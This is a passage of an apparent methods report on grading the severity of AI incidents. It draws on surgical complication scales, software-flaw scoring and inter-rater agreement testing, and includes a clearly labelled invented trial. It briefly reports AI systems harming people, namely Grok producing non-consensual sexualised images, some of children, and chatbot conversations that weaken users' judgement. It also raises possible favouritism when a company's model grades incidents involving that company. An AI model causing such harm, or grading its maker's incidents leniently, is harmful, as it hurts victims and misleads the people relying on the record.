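The square root makes each further complication add less to the score. A patient's first grade II adds 20.9 points, the second adds 8.7, the third 6.6 and the fourth 5.6. If surgeons added the single scores instead, four grade IIs would come to about 84, or twice the score for a grade IVa.

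Taking the square root does not change which patient ranks higher, because a larger sum always has a larger square root. The ranking depends on the weights, which count one grade IVa complication about as much as four grade IIs or 24 grade Is. The square root matters when researchers average the scores of many patients, as they do in trials.

Suppose two wards each have four patients and four grade II complications. In the first ward, every patient has one complication, and the average score is 20.9. In the second, one patient has all four and scores 41.8, so the average across the ward is 10.5 and the ward looks half as harmful. The formula therefore contains a value judgement that complications do less total harm when they all happen to one person. Someone who thinks it is worse for one patient to bear everything would want the second ward to score higher.

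The developers seem to have chosen the formula partly for statistical convenience. Bishara (2013), in *Validated index scores severity of postsurgical morbidity*, writes that they fitted the combined ratings to a normal distribution (a bell curve). They also checked the result by having a separate group of patients rate sets of complications, and these ratings matched the CCI closely (correlation 0.94). This is good evidence that the CCI puts combinations in the right order, but weaker evidence that the scores are the right size, because scores that were always 20 points too high would correlate just as well.

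*Development and validation of a new score for measuring post-operative complications* (2018) argues that the CCI's scores for combinations of complications are too high. The researchers asked 49 experienced surgeons about nine sets of scenarios. Of the 441 answers, 281 matched a rival score with lower values for combinations and 143 matched the CCI. This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had designed the rival score themselves and all the surgeons worked in India. But the result does show that surgeons and patients may disagree about how complications add up, even when they agree about each one.

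The CCI predicts patients' outcomes better than the worst grade alone. *The Current State of Postoperative Complication Grading Scales* (2026), a systematic review, found that 33 of 36 studies comparing the two favored the CCI, based on outcomes such as length of stay or cost. Its correlation with patients' own health after surgery was much weaker, at −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

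Surgeons also have to decide what counts as one complication. After a stomach bypass, the new join can become too narrow, and a doctor may have to stretch it several times. *Comparative analysis of linear- and circular-stapled gastrojejunostomies in Roux-en-Y gastric bypass* counted a planned series of these procedures as one complication, and added a second only if the narrowing came back. Abbassi and colleagues recommend counting every repeated procedure separately. A planned series of three grade IIIa procedures scores 26.2 under the first rule and 45.4 under the second, which is more than a single grade IVa complication scores. Five experts wrote the Abbassi team's recommendations, based on 89 surgeons' answers to 20 difficult scenarios.

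### Why AI severity levels cannot simply be averaged

The AI databases have severity levels but no weights, so averaging the level numbers can mislead. Suppose there are ten privacy incidents, all at level 3, and ten financial incidents, eight at level 2 and two at level 5. The averages are 3.0 and 2.6, so privacy looks worse. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, as the designers of the nuclear scale INES intended for theirs, the financial incidents are about 20 times as bad in total. The levels only rank severity, so we cannot tell from them which comparison is right.

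Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by counting incidents instead of averaging levels. For each type of harm in the MIT tracker, they count the incidents at each of five severity levels, with separate counts for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the severity levels.

Economists measure income inequality in a similar way. A Lorenz curve shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive, and the Gini index expresses the inequality as one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several columns at once. The researchers take all 32 possible sets of rows and calculate each set's share of each column's total. Each set's shares are the coordinates of a point, and the zonoid is the solid shape that encloses these points. The shape is larger when the incidents are spread more unevenly.

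This calculation doesn't use the level numbers, so it makes no assumption about the distance between levels, but it also ignores their order. The result would be the same if every incident moved from level 1 to level 5. Environmental harm has the highest score on one of the paper's indices, 0.4612, although nearly all environmental incidents are at the lowest level. The score would be 0.462 if every incident were at a single level. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

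They also use a second measure that does take account of the order, the AIH score from Vei and colleagues. It plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level and takes the area under the curve. Direct environmental harm comes last on this measure, at 0.2499, and malicious content comes first, at 0.3588. This is a much more sensible ranking by severity. However, the ranks are evenly spaced, and the area then works out as:

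AIH = (average rank − ½) / number of levels

The tracker's data have six levels, from 0 to 5, so an incident at level 1 has rank 2. If every incident were at level 1, the score would be (2 − ½) / 6, or 0.25, almost exactly the figure for environmental harm. Used this way, AIH ranks the types of harm in the same order as an average of the level numbers would and, like the average, it assumes that the steps between levels are equal.

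The simplest and safest way to summarize ordered levels is to publish the number of incidents at each one. In the MIT data, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents have level 1 for direct financial harm and ten have level 5. Readers can apply their own weights to those counts, or skip the weights and see how many incidents reached a given level.

### The Grok images

Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on an incident in which thousands of people separately used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Some of the images showed children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

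Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale. They graded all the images as one cluster because the images had a common cause, but even the cluster scored no higher than 3 for any type of harm.

Grouping the images dealt with the number of victims, but graders also needed a way to combine different types of harm. If they took only the highest level, the incident would stay at 3 no matter how many types of harm reached 3. The researchers' overall judgement of 4 or 5 seems right, but it did not come from the scale. The scale described deaths and losses in numbers and had no good description of humiliation or distress.

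Adding up the types of harm would raise the grade, but it could count the same injury several times. One image might get a 3 for privacy, a 3 for psychological harm and a 3 for civil rights, all because of the same humiliation. Some ear, nose and throat surgeons counted a single wound infection several times in this way. Describing psychological harm better would be safer than using a formula to make up for a poor description.

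Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity when the victims are especially vulnerable, since a sexualised image of a child is worse than one of an adult. This would help grade the Grok images, but without a fixed list of vulnerable groups, graders would disagree about when to apply the rule.

### Grading the cluster

The most direct remedy is to grade related events together. Gomez and colleagues do this by grouping incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, a model capability or a context. The EU's rules for financial firms already require something similar for computer failures with the same root cause.

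This needs no new scale, and it stops a company from splitting a large incident into small ones. It works best when one organisation runs the system and can see that the failures have a common cause. Outsiders often can't see this, as with the car crashes whose reports lack technical details.

Grading a cluster by its total can also make trivial harm look grave. If a chatbot overcharges two million customers by a dollar each, the total loss of $2 million is a grade 3 on the illustrative scale, the same grade as an injury that puts someone in hospital. Any product with enough users would eventually reach that grade. A cluster's record should therefore show the worst single grade and the number of people affected alongside the total grade. The overcharging and the Dutch scandal would both have a total grade of 3, but the worst single grade would be 1 for the overcharging and 3 for the Dutch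 scandal.

### Weighting and summing

An AI version of the CCI would give each severity level a weight and add the weights. Researchers could get the weights as the surgeons did, by asking experts and people at risk of the harm. Individual raters might disagree widely, but the median of several hundred ratings can still be stable.

The surgical formula would not transfer well, because the CCI combines several harms to one patient, whereas an AI incident often harms many people once. It may be reasonable to count a patient's fourth complication as adding only about a quarter as much as the first, but an incident's fourth victim suffers as much as the first did. With the square root, an incident that harmed 100 people would score only ten times as much as one that harmed a single person.

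A plain sum treats every victim equally. It also gives the same total however the harm is divided into incidents, provided nobody counts the same harm twice. The 600 overcharged customers lose a total of $1.2 million whether their losses count as one incident or 600. This makes a sum the best of these methods for comparing years or products.

The weakness of a plain sum is that enough small harms will outweigh a death. On the CCI, a grade I complication such as nausea scores 8.7 and a death scores 100, so twelve patients with nausea would count for more than one who died. The designers of an AI index could give death a much larger weight, but with any finite weight, enough small harms would still outweigh a death. They could instead publish deaths separately and sum only the other harms. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves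 value judgements, and that harms that are easy to count tend to get more attention.

### Watching the rate of a continuing harm

Some harm has no separate events to group or sum. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". One example is the possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people. Another is the potential of conversations with Claude to "disempower" users, broadly by weakening their own judgement or control. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

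For such harm, a regulator could set a tolerance and require a report when the rate exceeds it. Surgeons have used the CCI similarly. *Risk Factors for a High Comprehensive Complication Index after Splenectomy* describes a department that took its average score from August 2009 to December 2010 as a target. It then tracked its operations from 2011 to 2017 on a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of how far each patient's score is above or below the target. The line stays roughly level while results match the target and climbs if they get worse, even if no single patient's score is alarming.

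An AI company would first need to keep a continuous count, but the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic come from single studies. The count could also rise or fall because the company changed how it detects the harm, even if the harm itself stayed the same.

The choice of tolerance matters more than the choice of chart. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for sudden spikes, sustained increases and rates above a set level. A rule that flagged only increases would treat whatever harm existed when monitoring began as acceptable, so 500,000 people a week could become normal. The Bank of England's rules suggest a better approach, since financial firms must decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. A tolerance for AI could similarly combine a fixed limit with a limit on increases.

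It should cover the number of people as well as the rate. If ChatGPT's weekly users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, the number of people showing these signs would rise from about 500,000 to about a million.

A tolerance, such as a limit on the number of sexualised images per hour, can work much faster than a grade. That limit could have raised an alarm about Grok while people were still making the images, before anybody had counted the victims or decided where the incident ended. But an alarm does not show how bad the episode was, so someone would still need to grade the cluster afterwards.

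## Writing the grading rules and testing them

A one-page scale leaves graders a lot to decide. Grade 3 on the illustrative harm scale, for example, includes "lasting harm" without defining how long the harm has to last. A grading manual fills such gaps with rules, examples and rulings on past cases. Its editors draft the rules, have people grade incidents with them, rewrite the rule that caused most of the disagreements, and test again on different incidents.

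### What a case file must hold

Two graders who read different articles about an incident may disagree only because they know different things. Somebody should therefore assemble a case file first, and every grader should work from that file alone. For the illustrative scale, the file needs:

- what the AI system did and when, and whether it was in ordinary use or in a test
- how many people suffered harm, and what kind
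- what help they needed, such as a doctor or a court
- how much money they lost
- what stopped the event, if anything did
- the evidence that the AI system led to the harm, and any dispute about it
- the date of the latest source

An event also has to qualify as an AI incident before anyone grades it. Allmendinger and colleagues leave out spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless the record describes AI as part of how they work.

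The file should separate what the sources establish from what someone alleges. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) proposes a form that does this for reports of software flaws. Outsiders write these reports for a reward that usually grows with the severity of the flaw, and they often mix what the flaw did in a demonstration with what it could lead to. The form has one field for the observed effect and another for the reporter's claims, which graders don't score. A third field lists facts the report doesn't establish. For the suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, the death would go in the first field and the family's account of its cause in the second.

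Every field needs an entry, even if it is only "unknown", because gaps are easy to overlook. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. Eight checker designs scored flawed notes and correct versions of the same notes. They scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better version of this method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a checklist may help models more than people.

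The manual also needs a rule for unknown facts. One option is to have the grader write down the lowest and highest grades that the known facts allow:

- If the two are the same, the grade stands despite the gap.
- If they are neighbours, the grader enters the lower one, marks it provisional and records the range.
- If they are further apart, the incident is ungradable until somebody learns more.

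Suppose an article reports that a chatbot's advice on dosage made a woman ill, but not whether she saw a doctor or went to hospital. Her case could be grade 1, 2 or 3, so it is ungradable. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar rule when they estimate the total harm from a type of AI system. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate and treat that as a finding.

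A database should publish how many incidents it could not grade, since leaving them out would make the record look more complete than it is. Under a reporting law, a rating of "ungradable" should lead to a request for the missing facts, because otherwise a company could avoid its duty by saying as little as possible.

### A judgement, a tree or a formula

With the simplest scale, the grader reads the file and makes one overall judgement about which level's description fits best. This is quick and lets the grader consider unusual facts, but when two graders choose different levels, nobody can tell which point they disagreed on.

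Written descriptions of the levels make a large difference to this kind of grading. When two language models in the study by Fox and colleagues graded the importance of clinical details without a written rubric, kappa was 0.18. With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that test used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

A decision tree replaces the single judgement with questions in a fixed order. As a tree, the illustrative harm scale would look like this:

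1. Did anyone die? If so, the grade is 4, or 5 for ten or more deaths.
2. Did anyone need hospital treatment, lose their liberty or suffer lasting harm, or did losses exceed $1 million? If so, it is 3.
3. Did putting things right take a professional, a court or a public body, or did losses reach $1,000? If so, it is 2.
4. Did anyone suffer any other harm or loss, apart from time spent looking into the event? If so, it is 1.
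5. Does the file establish that there was none? If so, it is 0.

The grader stops at the first "yes". If an answer is unknown, the grader works out the grade for both possible answers, which gives the range that the rule for missing facts requires. If two graders disagree, the first question they answered differently is the one to rewrite. The drawback of a tree is that it cannot count several moderate harms as a severe one, which was the difficulty with the Grok images.

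The third form is a formula. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff use to score software flaws from 0 to 10, works this way. In version 3.1, a grader rates eight components. Four describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, three describe the damage to data and services, and one, "scope", records whether the damage reaches systems under a different authority. Each answer has a fixed weight. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, give the formula for the first four:

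exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The weight for attack vector is 0.85 if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and 0.55 if the attack has to be local. A flaw that needs no special conditions (0.77) and no privileges (0.85), but needs the victim to open a file (0.62), has an exploitability of 2.8 if the grader answers "network" and 1.8 if the answer is "local". A formula allows finer distinctions than a tree, but one disputed answer can move the result by a point.

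### How consistently people score software flaws

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four weaknesses each. The researchers concentrated on three components that experts said cause arguments, so agreement on typical components would probably have been higher. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when answers are as scattered as random ones.

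| Component | Weakness | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Intercepted connection | 60% network, 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| Attack vector | Flaw in the Chrome browser | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User interaction | Malicious code in a link | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Malicious code stored on a website | 58% required | 0.02 |
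| Scope | Five of the weaknesses | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The first row looks better partly because "network" and "adjacent network" are neighbouring answers, and the coefficient gives credit for near misses.

Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of them each rescored two of the same weaknesses, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeat scores, 51 (43%) fell in a different level. Two of the four retested weaknesses were each the lack of a precaution, which arguably doesn't belong on the scale, but participants changed the levels of the other two just as often.

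Neither years of experience nor a training course made a detectable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but only about a quarter of participants normally did so, and about 30% had never read them. The guidance is spread over three documents, while 77% of participants worked from an online calculator. On one question about the rules, 57% chose the same wrong definition of "availability" and 38% chose the right one. Graders would probably use an AI manual more if each rule appeared in the grading form, beside the question it explains.

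A formula doesn't remove overall judgement either. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to get a low total, because a low score felt right. The total then looks like the result of eight separate assessments when it reflects one overall impression.

Wunder and colleagues mention SSVC, a rival system for software flaws that uses a decision tree, but they did not test it. The case for a tree therefore rests on how easily editors can trace a disagreement, not on evidence that people using one agree more often.

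### Boundary rules and worked examples

Most incidents are easy to grade, so the manual should focus on those that fall between two levels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents into types, has rules for borderline cases. It counts a regulator's fine as enforcement, a company's voluntary compensation as a financial remedy, and court-ordered damages as both. A table of difficult cases gives the answer and the reason for each.

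However, the two annotators who tested that scheme never saw those rules. They worked from shorter instructions that contained the names of the types and some general guidance. Their overall kappa of 0.76 is good, but it is not evidence that the boundary rules work. A test has to use the same manual that graders will use.

For the illustrative scale, the examples might include these invented cases:

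| Invented case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shopping assistant charges a customer twice, and the shop refunds her after one call | 1 | The provider's own staff don't count as professional help |
| A faulty system stops a family's benefits, and a tribunal restores them before they fall into debt | 2 | A public body had to put it right, and no harm lasted |
| A man spends four hours in a cell after a false face match | 3 | Any arrest is a loss of liberty, however short |
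| An article calls a tutoring app "traumatic" for pupils and gives no details | Ungradable | The word is the writer's opinion, and the file has no facts to grade |

### Drawing the test cases

A random sample contains too few severe incidents to test the top of the scale. Of the 100 incidents in CSET's first taxonomy, six were severe and at most one was critical. At that rate, editors would need more than 300 random incidents to get 20 severe ones. Instead, they can give each incident in the collection a rough grade, draw about the same number from each grade, and hide the rough grades from the graders. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* similarly used a sample of 300 records that included each type of response 10 to 50 times, or every available record if a type had fewer than 10.

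However, the sample no longer resembles the database, so its kappa doesn't predict the kappa for everyday grading, where most incidents are mild.

Graders should work alone and hand in all their grades before anyone discusses a case. They should also record separately whether an incident can be graded and, if so, what grade it gets, so that the two kinds of disagreement don't get mixed up.

### An invented trial

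The figures in this trial are made up to show the method. Editors draw 112 case files, in about equal numbers from each level of the illustrative harm scale. To keep the table small, they merge the top two grades, so any death is a 4. Two graders agree on whether an incident is gradable in 108 of the 112 files (kappa 0.78). Both grade the same 100 incidents:

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total |
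|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| A: 1 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A: 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 100 |
| Kappa for this grade | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.94 | |

The graders match on 15 + 14 + 11 + 9 + 18 = 67 incidents, so raw agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

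(0.19 × 0.18) + (0.20 × 0.21) + (0.24 × 0.22) + (0.18 × 0.20) + (0.19 × 0.19) = 0.20

kappa = (0.67 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.59

To calculate weighted kappa with linear weights, the editors compare the average gap between the two grades with the average gap expected by chance. All 33 disagreements are by a single grade, so the observed average is 0.33. The average expected by chance is 1.56, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33 / 1.56 = 0.79. Quadratic weights square each gap, which leaves the observed average at 0.33 but raises the average expected by chance to 3.79, so weighted kappa is 0.91.

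On Landis and Koch's scale, the same 100 pairs of grades show "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement, depending on the weights. The table shows that 18 of the 33 disagreements are between grades 2 and 3, which can't be seen from any of the three agreement scores.

Grader A gave the higher grade in eight of those 18 cases and grader B in ten. If one grader were simply stricter, nearly all would go the same way. When the editors reread the files, they find that most concern anxiety, damaged credit records or humiliation online, and that each grader had decided afresh every time whether the harm was "lasting". They add a rule:

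> Harm is lasting if a dated source shows that the person still had it 90 days after the event. If no source covers that date, the answer is unknown.

They also give two examples. A woman who still needs treatment for anxiety four months after a deepfake spread gets a grade of 3. If the last report on her is from the week of the event and mentions that she saw a therapist, she gets a provisional 2.

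Two different graders then use the revised manual to grade 100 new incidents. The table below gives the kappa for each boundary, calculated as if the scale had only two levels, one above the boundary and one below it.

| Boundary | First test: disagreements | First test: kappa | Second test: disagreements | Second test: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 7 | 0.77 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 0.87 | 6 | 0.88 |
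| 2 and 3 | 18 | 0.62 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Whole scale | 33 | 0.59 | 20 | 0.75 |

The new cases matter because the editors wrote the rule while looking at the original 18 files, so we would expect it to settle those.

The new rule improves agreement partly by assigning doubtful cases to grade 2, so harm that no journalist followed up will look milder than it was. The editors should follow up a sample of the provisional 2s to find out whether graders have often agreed on a 2 when the correct grade was 3.

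### How many cases and graders

Four results from related work show that small tests leave wide margins of error. *One note in three* (2026) tested a rubric for the severity of errors in clinical notes by comparing a physician's grades with those of language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* tested a rulebook for the causes of technical failures.

| Test | Cases | Kappa | 95% interval |
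|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | 20 | 0.63 (weighted) | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | 0.89 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Fox and colleagues, no rubric | 171 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| Fox and colleagues, with rubric | 683 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

With 20 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from fair to almost perfect. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the interval, as the last two rows show.

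In the invented trial, the usual approximation gives intervals of 0.47 to 0.70 for the first overall kappa and 0.65 to 0.85 for the second. These overlap, so the overall improvement is uncertain. The improvement at the boundary between grades 2 and 3 is clearer, because the interval rose from 0.46 to 0.78 before the change to 0.80 to 0.98 after it, with no overlap. About 100 cases are therefore enough to find a bad boundary and check whether a new rule fixed it. Showing that a boundary meets a fixed standard takes more cases. If the true kappa is 0.85, it takes roughly 450 to show that it is above 0.8.

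A trial with two graders shows only how well those two agree. The manual will look worse than it is if one of them grades unusually, and better than it is if they trained together. Using more graders need not mean more grading in total. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) had two of its 16 volunteers grade each of 390 items, in varying pairs, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the changing pairs. If six editors shared the 200 gradings in the invented trial, each would do about 33.

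### How much agreement is enough

In the first invented test, grader A put 37 incidents at grade 3 or above and grader B put 39, so a chart of serious incidents would look almost the same whichever grader's results were used. But they disagreed about whether 18 of the incidents reached grade 3. If a law required companies to report incidents at grade 3 or above, whether 18 companies had to report would depend on who graded their incidents.

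A kappa of about 0.6 at the boundary is therefore tolerable for a trend chart, as long as the errors go in both directions. If all 18 disagreements had gone in the same direction, the two totals would have differed by 18, but kappa would have been nearly the same. Anyone who plans to publish a chart should therefore compare the graders' totals as well as checking kappa.

A legal duty needs agreement of at least 0.8, which liver surgeons reached on two levels. The second invented test meets this on its best estimate, with five disagreements instead of 18. Even then, some companies near the threshold would get a different grade from a different official, so the law would need a way to challenge a grade.

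### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more incidents than people can. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models sort 6,639 security incidents into 20 types of risk by majority vote. Models also make it practical to change the rules. After a revision like the 90-day rule, editors have to regrade a database's old records, or the grades from before and after the change will mean different things. Regrading 1,600 incidents would take a few editors months, but a model could do it in a day.

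Before relying on a model, editors should check its grades level by level, because an overall accuracy figure can hide poor results at one level. When Lambros and Wilson compared the models' labels with a human reviewer's, 93% matched in the two best categories, but only 13% matched in the worst, attacks on the stores of data that models search.

Models may also err mostly in one direction. Feng and colleagues had eight models score 240 reports of software flaws. At best, a model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for answering "medium" every time. The scores were mostly too high. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires confidence that no such route exists. When reports left out details,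 the models tended to assume the worst case. News stories about AI can lead models to make the same mistake.

Those eight models are well behind current ones, but newer models still have the problem to some extent. In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 5.5 read a report about a missing password check and inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1, but gave it 4.2 when it read the same facts on the structured form. It is unclear which score was closer, because the two published scores for that flaw are 8.1 and 3.5.

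A model may also leave part of the scale unused. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model used only three of five labels in fifty judgements, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a person.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues had six models rate the components of severity for more than 31,000 software flaws. All six were wrong about the effect on availability for 28.7% of the flaws, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the official scores, but combining the six models raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence for a grade than agreement among three people who graded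 separately.

The same study found that accuracy rose sharply when the prompt included a flaw's official identifier, because the models reproduced the published score from their training data. Test files for AI incidents should therefore leave out database numbers and existing grades. Famous incidents will still be recognisable, so some test cases should be newer than the model.

Editors should also run the model several times on each file and report how often the grade changes. In the MIT pilot, that rate varied widely between models. It is safer still to have the model answer the questions in the decision tree and let ordinary software work out the grade. Two of the models Feng and colleagues tested chose CVSS answers that give a score of 10.0 but calculated it as 9.8. Any case that depends on an unknown fact should go to a person.

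An AI model used to grade AI incidents may come from the company whose product caused the harm. In 2025 the MIT tracker used Anthropic's Claude to grade every incident, including any that involved Anthropic. Editors can test for favouritism by changing the company's name in a file and comparing the two grades. To grade real incidents, they could use models from two companies and have a person grade any incident that involves either company. People's scores also seem to vary with where they work. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the CVSS scores that software companies and other bodies assign with those in the US national database, and found that the differences varied by type of organisation.

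### How a test can mislead

People who wrote the grading rules know what they meant even where the rules leave something out, so testing the rules on them may not reveal the gaps. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports a kappa of 1.00 for two graders sorting 20 AI incidents into types of failure. One grader was Bajaj, who had devised the types, and Bajaj discloses that the other wrote related work cited in the paper. Even if neither had known the scheme beforehand, 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a disagreement rate of one in seven. The test also didn't cover the dataset's severity field, so the perfect score is no evidence about the severity grades.

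In *One note in three*, the physician who wrote the severity rubric matched the models' grades on 14 of 20 facts (70%), and an independent clinician using the same rubric matched them on 9 of 12 (75%). Both samples are too small to show whether writing the rubric raised agreement, so it would be safer to test a rubric with people who didn't write it.

The choice of cases can raise or lower the measured agreement. Editors who pick incidents with full and clear records will get a higher kappa than graders would reach in everyday use, where some records are thin. Wunder's team chose components that people argue about, which can lower it. Reports should therefore describe how the researchers drew the cases and how many they rejected.

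If graders discuss a case before recording their separate scores, no one can later measure how much they disagreed. Feng and colleagues tested models against scores that companies had agreed with the people who found the flaws, and no record shows how far apart the two sides began. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the models' error is disagreement that any two experts would have had. The reviewer who worked with Lambros and Wilson labelled each incident before seeing the models' votes, then made a final decision after seeing them. The first label is the one to use for measuring agreement, since the votes may have influenced the final decision.

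Reports should also give more than one measure of agreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 568 criticisms from human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7%, but kappa was only 0.12. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* is a good model for reporting grades on an ordered scale. Besides alpha, it gives the share of exact matches (85.4%), the share within one point (96.2%) and the number of pairs that differed by the maximum of three points (two out of 390).

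## Getting a scale adopted and checking how it is used

Testing a grading manual shows how well people can apply it, but not whether they will adopt the scale or record the events that need grading. The Clavien-Dindo classification has spread to many fields of surgery, but an audit at the hospital that created it found that doctors had left about 80% of complications out of the database, although they had graded the rest almost perfectly.

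### From one hospital's proposal to a standard

Three surgeons in Zurich proposed the 2004 scale. Its use was voluntary, and most other surgeons had ignored the 1992 version, but they took up this one. By 2010 the 2004 paper had more than 330 citations. *The Anniversary Study* (Abbassi, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at over 27,000 and calls the paper the most cited article in surgery. It also reports that by July 2023 researchers had chosen the scale, the CCI or both to measure complications in 1,327 randomised trials, with more than 200 new trials added each year.

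Routine use probably helped. In Zurich, surgeons discussed the grade of every complication at a weekly meeting, and the hospital's database displayed the definitions with common examples. Specialist societies also wrote the scale into their guidance. The European Association of Urology published a guideline on reporting complications. *Complications and health-related quality of life after robot-assisted versus open radical cystectomy*, a review of trials of bladder removal, used a form from that guideline to judge how well each trial had reported them. One item on the form is whether the researchers used the Clavien-Dindo scale, so a trial that didn't use it could score lower.

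In 2009 the scale's designers and some of its users published a five-year review, *The Clavien–Dindo Classification of Surgical Complications*, which has the same title as Dindo's later chapter. Seven centres on different continents, all routine users of the scale already, graded 11 deliberately difficult cases and agreed 89% of the time. The reviewers used the disagreements to clarify some definitions but did not change the principle of grading complications by their treatment. They also wanted surgeons to stop using the words "minor" and "major", which still appeared in about a third of the publications they examined.

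Formal consensus came much later, at the Outcome4Medicine conference in Zurich in June 2022. *Measuring the quality of medical interventions* (Clavien, 2023) describes its method, the "Zurich-Danish model", which separates the experts from the people who decide. Nine panels of experts answered set questions in reports that a layperson could follow. An independent jury and the audience questioned the experts at the public conference, and the jury then wrote the recommendations. The jurors understood the various interests involved but did not work on the issue themselves.

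The jury recommended the Clavien-Dindo scale and the CCI for measuring complications. It also wanted hospitals to measure outcomes at standard times and to collect patients' own reports, which the 2004 scale had left out, through standard questionnaires. *Nature Medicine* published the results as *Consensus recommendations on how to assess the quality of surgical interventions* (2023). The European and American surgical associations then discussed them at a joint symposium in Bordeaux, summarised in *Quality and Outcome Assessment for Surgery* (Chiche, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

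The jury's independence mattered because professors from Zurich, where the scale was created, led the conference, and Clavien co-wrote the published recommendations. Organisers can still influence a jury through their choice of questions and experts. For an AI scale, the experts could be developers, database editors and safety researchers, and the jury could be accident investigators, judges and insurers who don't work on AI.

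### Rulings on difficult cases

Surgeons still had practical questions about grading after the jury's endorsement. Abbassi's team collected these questions from the weekly meetings in Zurich, from visitors to the scale's websites, and from cases on which earlier surveys had found no consensus. They turned the questions into test scenarios and invited 163 surgeons from their own network to grade them. Just over half replied. Five experts, including Clavien, then made the rulings and published their guidance in 2024.

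One ruling tells surgeons to count both complications when one leads to another. Suppose a leak needs a second operation (grade IIIb) and the patient's kidneys then fail (grade IVa). The CCI is 54.2 if both count, but 42.4 if the surgeon records only the kidney failure.

Another ruling concerns invasive examinations that find nothing. A surgeon who suspects a leak may look inside the abdomen under general anaesthetic and find the join intact. Under the 2024 guidance there is then no complication to grade, although a grader who looked only at the procedure might choose IIIb.

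The group also decided that surgeons should count complications that were expected or unrelated to the operation. This supports the Vienna surgeons who put deaths from advancing cancer in grade V. It is harder to reconcile with the 2004 rule that excludes after-effects inherent in an operation from the scale. The study's protocol had called one group of its scenarios "expected sequelae", so the decision may have moved the boundary between after-effects and complications.

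| Year | Step | Who decided | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | First scale | Clavien and Strasberg | A proposal that few took up |
| 2004 | Current scale | Three surgeons, who also surveyed 144 others | A proposal that many took up |
| 2009 | Five-year review | 15 authors, including the scale's designers | A review by designers and users |
| 2022 | Recommendation of the scale and the CCI | An independent jury | Formal consensus |
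| 2024 | Rulings on difficult cases | Five experts, after a survey | One group's guidance |

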